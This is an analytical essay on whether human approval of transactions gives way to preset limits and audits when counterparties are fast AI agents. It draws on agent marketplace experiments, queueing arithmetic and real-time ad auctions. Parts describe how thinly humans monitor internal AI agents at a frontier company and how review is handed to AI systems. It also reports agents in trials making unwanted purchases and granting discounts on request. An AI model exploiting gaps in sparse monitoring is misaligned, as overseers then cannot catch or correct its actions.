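# Human review when the other side of a transaction acts at machine speed

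## The claim and its terms

Many transactions have a human checkpoint, a point at which they cannot go ahead until a person has approved them. For example, a manager signs a purchase order, or a shop owner agrees to a discount. Waiting for approval matters little while the counterparty (the other side of the transaction, such as a buyer, seller, bidder or payee) also works at human pace. It matters more when software acts for the counterparty, answers within seconds and deals with thousands of others at once. Writers on industrial control, weapons and, more recently, AI have argued that this kind of pressure pushes people out of decisions. It is difficult to establish whether this happens in ordinary commerce, because firms also remove checkpoints for reasons unrelated to the counterparty.

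### One purchase, handled twice

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a one-week marketplace that the company set up in December 2025 for 69 of its employees. Each employee spent less than ten minutes telling Claude, the company's AI model, what they wanted to sell and what they might buy. A Claude agent with a $100 budget then posted offers, haggled and closed deals on that person's behalf. The agents never asked their owners for approval, and nobody could intervene once trading had begun. In the run that counted, they closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. When the employees met to exchange the goods, one found that his agent had bought him the same snowboard he already owned, a purchase Anthropic says a person probably would not have made.

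With a checkpoint in the same purchase, the agent finds the snowboard and settles a price, then messages its owner and waits for his answer before buying. The owner reads the message, remembers the board he has at home and declines. The decision takes him a few seconds, but hours may pass before he sees the message, and in the meantime the seller's agent can sell the snowboard to somebody else.

The checkpoint works here because the owner knows something the interview did not bring out. Other errors are obvious to almost anyone who looks. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how a Claude agent running a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. A person approving each order would very likely have rejected the fish. In an earlier trial at Anthropic's own office, the agent sold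 metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts when employees asked for them.

A human checkpoint is good at catching a purchase nobody wanted, but much worse at catching one that cost too much. In two of four parallel runs of its marketplace, Anthropic gave each participant an even chance of being represented by a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. When an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent, the average price was $24.18, compared with $18.63 when Opus agents dealt with each other. Yet participants rated the two models' deals as about equally fair, at 4.06 for Haiku and 4.05 for Opus on a seven-point scale where 4 is even. They gave these ratings afterwards and at leisure, so they would probably not have noticed the difference in a hurried approval either. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), an experimental study of AI agents that negotiate consumer purchases with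 each other, likewise found that users with less capable agents face significant losses against stronger ones.

### Degrees of oversight

The usual vocabulary belongs to the debate about robotic weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) classifies these weapons by the role people play in them. A weapon with a human in the loop can select targets and use force only on a human command. A weapon with a human on the loop acts under the supervision of an operator who can override it. A weapon with a human out of the loop acts without any human input. Official terms do not always match these categories. *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic (IHRC), notes that the US Defense Department's term "autonomous weapon system" covers both on-the-loop weapons and those with no human involvement.

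In trade, "human in the loop" means that a person approves each action before it takes effect. "Human on the loop" means that software acts by itself while a person watches, can stop it, and reviews some or all of its actions afterwards. "Preset limits", as used here, are rules that a person fixes in advance, such as a budget, a price floor or a list of approved sellers, within which the software decides alone. They often go together with a human on the loop. For example, the American Security Project, a US think tank, defines on-the-loop systems as machines that act "within predefined parameters" while a human may intervene or abort.

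These arrangements fit on one scale, which runs from approving every action to reviewing afterwards.

| Arrangement | What the person does | What happens to the snowboard |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Approves or refuses each purchase before it takes effect | The owner refuses it |
| Preset limits, with exceptions sent to a person | Fixes the rules beforehand and decides only the cases that fall outside them | The agent buys it, unless the price breaks the budget or a rule excludes sports gear |
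| Human on the loop, watching live | Follows the dealing and can stop it | The agent buys it, unless the owner is watching at that moment |
| Human on the loop, reviewing afterwards | Reads some or all of the record after the deals have closed | The owner finds it later, then resells the board or changes the rules |

The arrangements also differ in how much human time they take. If people approve every purchase, the review capacity required (the number of decisions the available people can examine in a given time) grows with the number of purchases. Setting a budget takes the same few minutes whether the agent buys ten things under it or ten thousand.

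A system's label alone does not determine where it belongs on the scale. Human Rights Watch counts a weapon as fully autonomous if it nominally has a human on the loop but the supervision is too limited to make a difference. The same caution applies to calling a clerk a reviewer if the clerk has two seconds for each payment and approves them all. Here, a person reviews a transaction only if they could have refused or stopped it, with enough time and information to do so for a reason. How review becomes a formality, through fatigue or other causes, is a separate subject.

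### A strong form and a weak form

The strong form of the claim is that human review of individual transactions disappears wherever counterparties act at machine speed, because firms that keep it lose deals to firms that have dropped it, until no firm in the market keeps it. A single market would refute this if fast software acts on one side and people on the other side still approve each transaction without losing business as a result.

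The weak form of the claim is that review moves from approving single transactions to setting limits, handling exceptions and auditing a sample of finished deals. This is much harder to refute, because almost any remaining human involvement could pass for review that has moved. The claim is meaningful only if the later review can change something, for example by tightening a limit, reversing a deal or switching the software off. The scale of that review also matters.

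*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety research organisation Apollo Research, collects what AI companies have disclosed about supervising the AI agents they use internally. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of those. On paper this is the weak form, since software examines everything and passes the doubtful cases upwards. But the monitors flag only one or two records in every thousand, and people read only one in two thousand of the flagged records. Whether human review has moved or mostly gone here is a matter of judgement, and a defender of the strong form could fairly cite this case as support.

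If the strong form of the claim is true, a person can keep approving individual transactions only where something slows down all parties together. If the weak form is true, most of the useful work is writing good limits and checking transactions well afterwards.

### Where the idea comes from

The oldest of the main sources, *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), examines what remains for the human operator once a computer controls an industrial process. Bainbridge argued that if engineers can specify a decision in full, a computer will make it faster than a person, take more factors into account and apply the criteria more accurately. The operator therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge "at some meta-level" whether its decisions are acceptable. Even that is doubtful, because the company installed the computer because it considered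 human judgement not good enough, so it is unclear whose decision should prevail. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. For the operator to keep supervising in detail, she wrote, the computer would have to decide by methods, and at a rate, that the operator can follow, even where this is technically less efficient.

The retreat to a "meta-level" is an early version of the weak form of the claim. But Bainbridge's plant has no counterparty who might walk away while the operator thinks. Her reasoning also covers decisions that engineers can specify in full, and the snowboard purchase was not one of these. The owner was competent to check the agent, because the deciding fact was at his home and not in the software. In purchases like that one, the checker's difficulty is delay, not lack of competence.

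The idea of an opponent that acts at machine speed came from writing on autonomous weapons. By 2001 the theme was established enough for the US Army War College's quarterly to publish *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking* (Adams, 2001). The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* gives the core of the military argument, which is that an adversary whose machines observe, decide and act without human approval runs its cycle at machine speed, while a side that requires approval does not. The essay limits this argument to a specific class of decisions, where the difference in speed between attack and defence is becoming decisive, and holds that people add value in planning, logistics and much else. It is thus closer to the weak form than its title suggests. An article in Foreign Policy (2018) compared a "flash war" to flash crashes in markets, in which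 trading programs drive prices down within minutes.

War Room (2026), an online publication of the same war college, carries a different argument, that putting people inside machine-speed decision systems may make the systems perform worse. On this view, a commander might remove the human even if no enemy had done so first. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same mismatch between human and machine speed. It treats the collapse of on-the-loop supervision into rubber-stamping as a danger of autonomous weapons, not a reason to remove people.

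The military case applies only partly to commerce, because the slower side in combat may be destroyed, while a seller who answers too slowly loses a sale and may win the next one. Competitive pressure should therefore be weaker on average in trade than in war, and should vary considerably with how much a single lost deal costs.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls a human in the loop "often impractical" for AI systems in general, for three reasons. Decisions may come too quickly, as in chat applications with millions of users. Human bias and error can amplify risks as errors compound. People also show automation bias, trusting the system more than it deserves. Only the first reason concerns speed, and its example is as much about volume as about speed. The report also regards human oversight as essential in some safety-critical uses, so it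 does not support the strong form of the claim.

The most recent arguments centre on competition between firms. Pistillo and colleagues use the word "handoff" for AI companies passing research work, then the review of that work, and finally decisions about it to their own AI agents. A process can run only as fast as its slowest stage, so each stage that a company automates makes keeping the remaining human stages a greater disadvantage. Rivalry adds to this pressure because companies expect that an early lead could become permanent. Pistillo and colleagues predict that people will eventually leave the process altogether, but they say that people still set the higher-level directions and make the consequential decisions on whether to go ahead.

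### Other reasons for removing the reviewer

Firms also drop reviewers to save money or for convenience, whatever the counterparty does. This is the main confound for the claim, and it appears in the sources that support it. Bainbridge observed that designers may regard the operator as "unreliable and inefficient" and so want to eliminate him. Human Rights Watch lists three attractions of autonomous weapons for armed forces, and only one, shorter response time, relates to a fast opponent. The other two are needing less manpower and reducing the risk to soldiers.

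Anthropic left the human checkpoint out of its marketplace to see what agents would do alone, not because the sellers were too quick for a reviewer. It added that it does not think agents should operate this way in the real world. Many participants enjoyed being spared the haggling, and 46% of those asked would have paid for such a service. Convenience on this scale could reduce the number of checkpoints even in a market where every counterparty was slow.

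Human review may also decline for reasons other than the speed of the other side. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) cites the economist Thomas Schelling's 1960 insight that a party can gain a strategic advantage by handing its bargaining to an agent whose incentives differ from its own. A seller might stay out of the negotiation for that reason alone, even if the buyer were slow to answer. In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that extended use of AI systems wears down the abilities that oversight requires, and that the current design of AI agents adds to the loss. Their argument does not depend on a fast counterparty. Better software is another possible cause. By Anthropic's own measure, as Pistillo and colleagues report it, Claude "led" under 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August.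 Pressure from rivals could explain such a rise, and so could a more capable model.

Three tests help to tell these causes apart.

If firms drop human review because their counterparties act faster, checkpoints should disappear soon after the counterparties automate, and should last longer at similar firms whose counterparties remain slow. If firms drop it to save money, checkpoints should disappear in both groups when review software becomes cheap or wages rise. Dates alone are weak evidence because the same software often reaches both sides of a market in the same year, so the comparison between groups matters more.

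The claim requires that firms lose sales or get worse prices when they wait for human review, and that loss should be measurable. Comparing slow firms with fast ones can mislead because slow firms are often also smaller or less well run. Better evidence comes from a single firm that answers some requests quickly and others slowly for reasons unrelated to the requests. A firm may also drop its reviewers because it wrongly expects to lose business by keeping them. In that case the pressure is a real motive, but the market did not impose it.

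**Did review return when the rules slowed everyone?** A law or market rule sometimes imposes the same delay on all parties, so that nobody gains by skipping a check. If speed had driven the reviewers out, some of them should come back once the delay gives them time to work. If the firm dropped them to save money, the delay gives it no reason to bring them back. So if review returns, that is strong evidence that speed had driven it out. If it doesn't, the reason is less clear, because the people who knew how to review may have left or lost the skill. Bainbridge raised this concern about automated plants, whose operators were relying on skills they had learned under manual control and which the next generation would not have.

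## What a reviewer costs when the other side answers in seconds

A firm that makes its counterparties wait for a human reviewer can lose out in four ways. The other side may stop accepting answers before the reviewer decides, a rival may answer first, a price already on offer may become wrong while the reviewer considers a new one, or requests may arrive faster than the available reviewers can read them. Each problem can occur without the others, and hiring more reviewers helps mainly with the last.

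### Four ways to lose by waiting

A buyer's software may set a response deadline. If the deadline is shorter than a person's reaction time, nobody can review the individual transaction. A person needs roughly a quarter of a second to press a button when a light comes on, and several seconds to read even a short offer. Auctions for online advertising finish in a fraction of a second. Spending more on reviewers does not help, because ten people cannot read one offer faster than one person can. The firm has to write its rules in advance or stay out of the market. A person can meet a deadline of an hour if their queue is short enough.

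Where no deadline applies, the buyer may still take the first acceptable answer. The time a reviewer has then depends on the quickest rival. A seller that spends two minutes on review loses nothing if every other seller takes five minutes, but it can lose the sale if one of them answers in a second. So when one seller drops its reviewers, the others risk losing more sales by keeping theirs, and the strong form of the claim relies on this effect. But a fast seller has no advantage if the buyer collects offers until the evening and then compares them.

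Slow review can also lead a firm into deals it regrets, by leaving a stale quote on offer, which is a price that new information has made wrong. Suppose news changes the right price once an hour on average, and a person takes six minutes to approve each correction. The price is then wrong for about a tenth of the time. Most human customers would not notice, and most of those who bought in that window would have bought anyway. Software that checks every second will find each error, and it can buy only when the error is in its favour. Securities dealers know this problem well, and shops whose rivals reprice automatically face a version of it. A firm can let software withdraw the old price at once and have a person approve only the new one, but then it has nothing on offer for six minutes and a rival can take the sale.

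The remaining problem is volume. Software makes it easy for one applicant to send hundreds of job applications, or for one programmer to submit changes to dozens of projects. Even if each item can wait a week, the wait grows when more arrive each week than people can read.

### How a queue grows

Queueing theory gives the waiting time. Suppose one reviewer needs *s* seconds for an average item, and items arrive at an average rate of λ per second. The load, ρ = λ × *s*, is the share of the reviewer's time that the arrivals take up. The average time *W* that an item spends in the system, from arrival to decision, is

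*W* = *s* / (1 − ρ)

The formula follows from two equations. A new item waits for the items ahead of it and then takes *s* seconds itself, so with an average of *N* items ahead, *W* = *s* + *N* × *s*. The average number of items in the system equals the arrival rate multiplied by the time each one stays, so *N* = λ × *W*. Substituting this into the first equation gives *W* = *s* + ρ × *W*, which rearranges to the formula. It holds when items arrive randomly and independently, review times vary randomly (many short, a few long), and the queue has run long enough to settle.

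With 60 seconds an item, the results are as follows.

| Items arriving per hour | Load ρ | Average time from arrival to decision |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.50 | 2 minutes |
| 50 | 0.83 | 6 minutes |
| 55 | 0.92 | 12 minutes |
| 59 | 0.98 | 1 hour |
| 60 or more | 1 or more | The queue never clears |

At 50 items an hour, the reviewer still has ten idle minutes in every hour, yet the average item waits five minutes for a one-minute review. The wait comes from items arriving in bunches, since the reviewer cannot save idle minutes for the next bunch. At 70 items an hour, the backlog grows by ten items an hour and reaches 80 by the end of an eight-hour shift.

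Real queues can be milder than this. If every review took exactly 60 seconds, the averages would be 3.5 minutes at 50 items an hour and about half an hour at 59. The full hour in the table also takes many days of uninterrupted work to build up, so a reviewer who starts each morning with an empty inbox would not see it. But waits can also be longer than the formula predicts, because many agents may react to the same price change at once.

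At 59 items an hour, adding a second reviewer who shares the queue cuts the average turnaround from an hour to about 80 seconds. Hiring therefore works very well while volume is steady. It stops working when the other side can multiply its volume at almost no cost, since 6,000 items an hour would need more than 100 reviewers.

Faster decisions also make each review more expensive. If a review takes one minute of work and a firm wants decisions in an average of two minutes, it can give a reviewer only 30 items an hour and must still pay for the idle half hour. At a wage of $30 an hour, each review then costs $1.00, twice the $0.50 paid for the minute of work.

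### When a review pays for itself

Whether a firm should bear these costs depends on what the reviewer prevents. It should keep the reviewer if

share of bad deals × share caught × loss per bad deal > cost of one review + fall in the chance of winning × margin

A review is worthwhile when the average loss it prevents exceeds its cost in wages and lost sales. Suppose that 0.5% of deals are bad, the reviewer catches 80% of those, and a bad deal loses $200. The average review then prevents a loss of $0.80. Suppose also that a review costs $0.50 in wages, and that waiting for it lowers the chance of winning a deal that earns $5 by 10 percentage points, an average loss of another $0.50. The total cost is $1.00, so the firm does better without the reviewer.

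Neither cost alone would be enough to make the firm drop review. If rivals were just as slow, the firm would pay $0.50 to prevent a loss of $0.80 and keep the reviewer. If the reviewer worked for nothing, the firm would lose only $0.50 in sales and would still keep the reviewer. A firm that drops review is therefore responding to both the wage and the other side's speed, and neither is clearly the sole cause. With the wage held at $0.50, the decision flips once waiting loses the firm more than 6 points.

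If a bad deal loses $2,000, review prevents an average of $8.00 in losses per deal and still costs $1.00, so the firm should clearly keep it. Without review, bad deals would cost the firm an average of $10 per deal, twice its margin, so it would lose money on its ordinary business.

High-value deals keep their reviewers partly because of the reviewer's wage. Checking a payment of $20,000 takes little longer than checking one of $200, while the possible loss is a hundred times larger. But larger deals usually earn more as well, which raises the cost of losing one. If both the loss and the margin in the first example grow tenfold, to $2,000 and $50, review prevents $8.00 in losses and costs $5.50. The firm still keeps the reviewer, though the advantage is smaller than before. If the drop from waiting were 20 points instead of 10, review would cost $10.50 to prevent the same $8.00, and no increase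 in deal size would justify it, because lost margin would grow faster than prevented losses. Deals keep their reviewers when a mistake can cost far more than the deal earns, as with bank transfers, where the bank earns a small fee and a wrong payment can lose the whole sum.

The rule is a simplification. A fuller calculation counts prevented losses only on the deals that the firm still wins, and reduces the value of each lost sale to account for the risk that the deal was bad. For a seller who would otherwise win every deal, this changes $0.80 against $1.00 to $0.72 against $0.90, which leads to the same conclusion. Uncertainty about the inputs matters more. A firm that examines 1,000 finished deals and finds five bad ones will estimate a share of 0.5%, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 1.2%. In the $200 example, a review would prevent between $0.32 and $1.92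 in losses, so the firm cannot tell whether it should keep the reviewer.

Sorting the deals first changes the result much more than any adjustment to the wage. Suppose software flags a tenth of the deals, and that tenth contains 80% of the bad ones. If 4% of the flagged deals are bad, reviewing one costs $1.00 and prevents a loss of $6.40 on average. Reviewing one of the other deals prevents a loss of only about $0.18. The firm should therefore review only the flagged deals, which also spares nine buyers in ten the wait. This arithmetic supports the weak form of the claim, but only if the software flags the right deals.

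In the *Business Times* opinion article *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB proposes a similar rule without the arithmetic. Pan suggests that banks place human review according to the effect on the customer, the value at risk, uncertainty, and whether the bank can reverse the action. In the formula, reversibility lowers the loss, because a deal that the firm can undo next week costs little if it turns out to be bad. Pan adds that a checkpoint may be necessary for audit or accountability even if the reviewer rarely intervenes, which the formula leaves out.

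### A simulated market where the first offer wins

A firm cannot easily measure how much a delay lowers its chance of winning a sale, because it does not see the sales it would have made by answering sooner. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) offers one estimate from a simulated market, built by a team mostly from Microsoft, in which AI agents act for both customers and businesses. A customer's agent can search for businesses, exchange messages and pay for an order. The businesses' agents answer questions and send priced proposals. At the start, customers' agents do not know the prices and businesses' agents do not know the budgets.

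The market uses invented data for two trades, Mexican restaurants and contractors. Each customer wants one to three items and one or two other features. One customer, for example, wants crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. A purchase satisfies the customer only if it includes everything on the list. The researchers value a satisfied request at twice the average price of its items, and the customer's benefit is that value minus the price paid. An agent therefore does best by finding the cheapest business that meets every requirement. The larger version of the market has 100 customers and 300 businesses, and the team ran each experiment five times.

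The commercial models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google, and Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 from Anthropic. The team also tested three open-weight models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3. When the search tool gave the agents the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. But when the number of search results rose from three to 100 in the restaurant market, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and by 65.4% with Sonnet 4.

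Bansal and colleagues then tested the effect of order in two ways. When they varied the positions of three identical businesses in the search results, the stronger commercial models chose each position about equally often. When they varied the order in which proposals reached the customer's agent, the first proposal won almost every time. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* web page, a shorter account of the same work, gives the shares by model.

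| Model | First proposal | Second proposal | Third proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 80% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-4b | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Bansal and colleagues report that the first proposal had an advantage of 10 to 30 times. The smallest advantage was 4.5 times, when GPT-4.1 chose contractors and the first proposal won 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. The larger Qwen3 model scored zero in every position and often failed to complete a payment in the market as a whole.

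The exact multiples are less certain than the overall pattern. Every share in the table is a multiple of one fifteenth, which suggests that each row rests on about 15 purchases. Sonnet 4.5's advantage of 14 to 1 would then mean 14 purchases against one, and a single different choice would roughly halve it. There is little doubt that the first proposal wins far more than its share, because 12 or more first choices out of 15 would almost never happen by chance.

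The paper's abstract describes the result as an advantage for response speed over quality. That goes further than the test, because Bansal and colleagues do not report that the later proposals were cheaper or better. If all three proposals were equally good, an agent that took the first one lost nothing and saved time. Their inference that a better proposal arriving late would also lose is reasonable, since an agent that pays at once never sees later proposals. The inference also fits the finding that benefits fell as search lists grew longer. They suggest that agents with more options talked to more unsuitable businesses and then accepted an early, poor proposal.

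If real buyers behaved like these agents, waiting would lose a seller far more than the 10 points in the example. A seller that fell from first place to third would lose about 47 points with GPT-4.1 as the buyer and 100 with GPT-4o. With the other figures unchanged, the reviewer would pay for itself only if a bad deal lost more than about $710 with GPT-4.1 or $1,375 with GPT-4o, compared with $250 at 10 points.

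Several features of the simulation limit how far these figures apply to real markets. The market is static, so no seller builds a reputation and no buyer learns from a bad purchase. Its requests are all-or-nothing, which makes it easy to recognise an acceptable offer and stop looking. The agents are also basic. Bansal and colleagues think the preference for the first offer may reflect a deeper limitation in how language models handle sequential choices, because it appeared in every model they tested. A buyer could probably remove much of this preference with ordinary software that holds all proposals for ten minutes before showing them to the model, though Bansal and colleagues did not test this. On its web page, Microsoft recommends that agents assist people rather than replace them, and calls oversight critical for high-stakes transactions.

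### Tests with later models

The tests published in 2026 are similar to this experiment but don't repeat it. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models 3,600 choices between real New York hotels and repeated each choice with the order swapped. Five models picked the first hotel listed at least 88% of the time, almost regardless of price or quality. All five were small open-weight models, such as Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B. The other 23, including GPT-5.4, responded to the hotels themselves, although one still chose the first option about 81% of the time. GPT-5.4 was also the most sensitive to price, so a slower seller with a lower price could win the sale, provided that the model was given both offers.

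That proviso matters because Kireyev's models saw all the options together. Most of the models that Bansal and colleagues tested also treated listed businesses evenly, but then took the first proposal to arrive. Kireyev's result therefore shows that strong models compare options well when they see them side by side. It is still unclear whether they now wait for the options to arrive.

Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, compared 7,000 shopping sessions by five models with data on human shoppers. The models searched more widely than people did, and a low rank in the list did less to reduce their chance of looking at an item. This counts against the idea that models generally stop searching early. By contrast, *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an audit of how sellers' marketing affects AI shoppers, reports a strong bias towards the first option, which any test based on choices has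 to control for.

Speed may also help without winning the sale outright. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) studies simulated auctions in which AI buyers and sellers both post prices. The side that moved first made widely varying opening offers, while the other side's opening offers clustered around the first offer, although the rules didn't require it. A seller whose reviewer delays the opening offer may therefore end up bargaining around a price set by a rival or the buyer. One smaller model partly reversed the pattern.

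None of these experiments combines a human reviewer, real money and a fast counterparty. Anthropic's marketplace came closest, but it compared stronger models with weaker ones, and its participants were volunteers in a pilot. The evidence on the cost of answering an AI buyer slowly therefore still comes from simulations.

### The price of oversight in a bank

There are better figures for the other cost in the rule, the review itself. People often quote McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026), which reports that human oversight makes up 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of an AI agent that handles customer service at a bank. Payments for the AI model's computation make up only 20 to 25%. Oversight is expensive partly because specialists in the bank's business and in risk often do it.

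The 70 to 75% figure covers only variable costs. Computing infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent count as fixed costs, so oversight is a smaller share of the total. Oversight's share would also rise if computation became cheaper, even if reviewers cost the same. McKinsey attributes its numbers to its own analysis and client work but gives no sample or method. The figure is best read as a consultancy's estimate for one kind of work. McKinsey notes that writing code, for example, uses far more computation, and that oversight may matter less in predictable tasks with few compliance needs.

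Banks review only some of an agent's runs for that money. McKinsey expects specialists to review 10 to 20% of runs when banks onboard new customers. If a similar share applied to customer service, reviewing every run would cost five to ten times as much. At that share, a reviewer who can handle 50 items an hour covers 250 to 500 runs an hour.

This calculation doesn't depend on how fast the customer answers. A person opening a bank account is as slow as ever, and the bank has the same reason to spend less on reviewers. McKinsey advises companies to redesign their work so that fewer exceptions arise and each review is simpler, which would reduce human checking even in a market with no fast counterparties. Its figures therefore support cost as an explanation for disappearing checkpoints at least as well as they support speed.

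McKinsey's illustration of a customer opening an account shows that a firm can automate heavily and keep paying reviewers. Five to seven agents do the work, and two to four teams of people oversee them. The total cost per customer, including those teams, falls from $50–$150 to $10–$30.

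## Real-time advertising auctions

Automated auctions sell much of the advertising on websites and in apps. A buyer has a fraction of a second to respond, which is too little time for a person to approve the purchase. Someone opening a bank account, by contrast, can wait a day while a person checks the file. Advertisers used to buy the same advertising space through people, and comparing the two methods helps show why people no longer approve each purchase.

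### From signed orders to single impressions

Under the older method, a buyer at an advertising agency negotiated with a publisher's sales staff over the dates, page position, price and number of impressions (each a single showing of an advertisement to one person). Both sides then signed an insertion order recording these terms. For example, an airline might order two million impressions on a newspaper's travel pages in March at $10 per thousand, for a total of $20,000. The signature was a point of human review, and the firms could take days over it because they settled the terms before the campaign began.

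Such an order sets one price for two million impressions, although a reader planning a trip is worth more to the airline than one who opened the page by accident. The trade publication PPC Land attributes the move to auctions to this difference in value, since an auction can price each impression separately as it appears. Exchanges such as Right Media and DoubleClick's AdX were selling impressions one at a time by the late 2000s.

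In November 2010, three companies that bid on behalf of advertisers and three that sell ad space for publishers started OpenRTB (RTB stands for real-time bidding), a common format for messages between the two sides. Their first release, a month later, covered only block lists, in which a party names in advance what it will not accept. The format for bids followed in February 2011.

### One auction, step by step

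1. A reader opens a page or an app, which asks an exchange, the service that runs the auction, for an advertisement.
2. The exchange sends a bid request to many bidders at once. A bidder is software that buys on behalf of advertisers. The request usually describes the page, the device and the reader, and gives the lowest price the seller will accept.
3. Each bidder compares the impression with its advertisers' targeting rules, estimates what it is worth, and checks how often this reader has already seen the advertisement. It then sends back a price and an advertisement, or declines.
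4. When the deadline passes, the exchange discards any answers still on their way and picks the highest bid it has received.
5. The exchange notifies the winner, and the advertisement loads on the page.

The bid request includes the deadline in a field called tmax. The *OpenRTB API Specification Version 2.5* (2016), from IAB Tech Lab, the online advertising industry's standards body, defines tmax as the maximum time in milliseconds that the exchange allows for receiving bids, including internet delay. The specification leaves the number to each exchange. Google's *Real-time Bidding* guide for developers gives a range that depends on the format and the type of auction, and the *OpenRTB Overview* from CloudX, an exchange for mobile apps, gives a longer default.

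| Where the deadline appears | Time allowed for a bid |
|---|---|
| Sample request for a video advertisement in OpenRTB 2.5 | 120 milliseconds |
| Sample request in OpenRTB 3.0 | 150 milliseconds |
| Google's exchange | 80 to 1,000 milliseconds |
| CloudX, default setting | 1,400 milliseconds |

The two sample values are only illustrations, but they fall within Google's range. Bidders have less time to decide than the full tmax, because it includes the time messages spend in transit. If a message takes 40 milliseconds to travel to the bidder and back, a 120-millisecond limit leaves 80 for the decision. Some requests pass through more than one exchange, and IAB Tech Lab's *OpenRTB Version 3.0* (2020) tells each intermediary to shorten the limit before passing the request on.

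Exchanges enforce these limits strictly. According to Google's *Real-time bidding for developers*, the exchange goes ahead after a fixed time with only the bids it has received. Google also counts late answers as errors and, according to a second PPC Land explainer, sends fewer requests to bidders whose error rate exceeds 15%. Even CloudX's limit of 1,400 milliseconds is too short for a person to read the request.

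### Where the deadline comes from

The specification defines real-time bidding as bidding for individual impressions "while a consumer is waiting". The deadline therefore exists because the reader may leave if the page is slow. PPC Land cites a Shopify analysis, which found that sales conversion was about 3.5% lower for every extra 100 milliseconds that a shop's main content took to load. That figure comes from online shops, and slow shops may differ from fast ones in other ways, but it suggests why publishers don't let an auction run for ten seconds.

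The first proposal had an advantage in the simulated market, but an ad exchange compares prices only after the bidding window has closed, so a bid that arrives after 20 milliseconds has no advantage over one that arrives after 110. An advertiser that had a person review each bid would fail even if all its rivals did the same, because the exchange would then receive no bids.

The case therefore gives little support to the strong form of the claim, though competition may have pushed advertisers to join the auctions in the first place. Those that stayed with insertion orders may have lost the most valuable readers to advertisers that bid for them individually. The history offers no clean test of this, because buying and selling companies developed the shared format together. Publishers also didn't have to sell each impression at the moment it appears. They could have kept selling in advance,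 as some still do under negotiated deals.

Cost would have ruled out the reviewer even without a deadline. In a study by the Association of National Advertisers, a US trade body, 21 companies paid $123 million for 35.5 billion impressions, or about a third of a cent each (ANA, 2023). A reviewer on $30 an hour who spent ten seconds on each one would cost about 8 cents per impression, some 24 times its price. Either the deadline or the wage alone would be enough to remove the reviewer here, unlike in the earlier example of a seller with a $5 margin.

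### What people decide beforehand

People still set a campaign's budget, the most its software may bid, the readers it should target and the sites it may buy from. If an advertiser sets a daily budget of $5,000 and a ceiling of $4 per thousand impressions, software that spends the whole budget buys at least 1.25 million impressions a day.

OpenRTB 3.0 includes some of these limits among the reasons a bidder can give for declining. The reasons include a blocked site, a daily cap reached for the reader or the website, and too little time left in the auction. Publishers also set limits, such as a minimum price and the kinds of advertising they refuse.

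The CloudX exchange matches category codes exactly, so blocking one category of advertisement does not block its subcategories. A publisher that wants to exclude a whole subject must list every code under it.

The protection a bid ceiling gives depends on the auction's pricing rule. According to PPC Land, display advertising exchanges mostly charged the winner slightly more than the second-highest bid until 2018 and 2019, when they began charging the winner its own bid. Under the old rule, an advertiser could safely bid the most it was willing to pay. Under the new rule, it would pay that amount every time it won, so buying platforms added software that estimates how far below the ceiling to bid. People therefore handed part of another decision to software because of a pricing change, although the deadline for bids had not changed.

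An exchange may still review the advertisement itself before it runs. The standard has separate codes for bids that lost because approval was pending and bids that lost because the exchange had refused the advertisement. Software may do some of this review. Reviewers have time because the advertisement exists before any reader arrives, and one approval covers every later impression.

### Where the money went

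Because nobody approves individual purchases, an advertiser's control depends on the limits it sets and on what it reads afterwards. ANA's *Programmatic Media Supply Chain Transparency Study* (2023) found both inadequate. It used log files from September 2022 to January 2023, which record the details of each impression. ANA reported that the average campaign ran on 44,000 websites. "Made-for-advertising" sites, which attract visitors with sensational headlines and show them many advertisements around poor content, took 21% of impressions and 15% of spending.

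ANA's report is inconsistent about the average of 44,000 sites, giving it as the figure for a campaign in one place and for a participating company in another. Reed Smith, a law firm that contributed to the study, gives a range from 3,627 to 222,534. If the average counts each of the 21 companies once, the largest figure alone raises it by about 9,000. Even 3,627 sites is more than most people would review. At one minute a site, that would take 60 hours, and 44,000 sites would take more than four months of full-time work.

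Judging by the shares of impressions and spending, an impression on a made-for-advertising site cost about a third less than one elsewhere. A bidder that aims to buy as many impressions as possible for its budget will choose these sites unless a limit excludes them. Kroll, the investigations firm that interviewed people in the industry for ANA, found that many advertisers set this aim. Agencies often earned more when they saved their clients money, and one agency manager described a race to the bottom on price.

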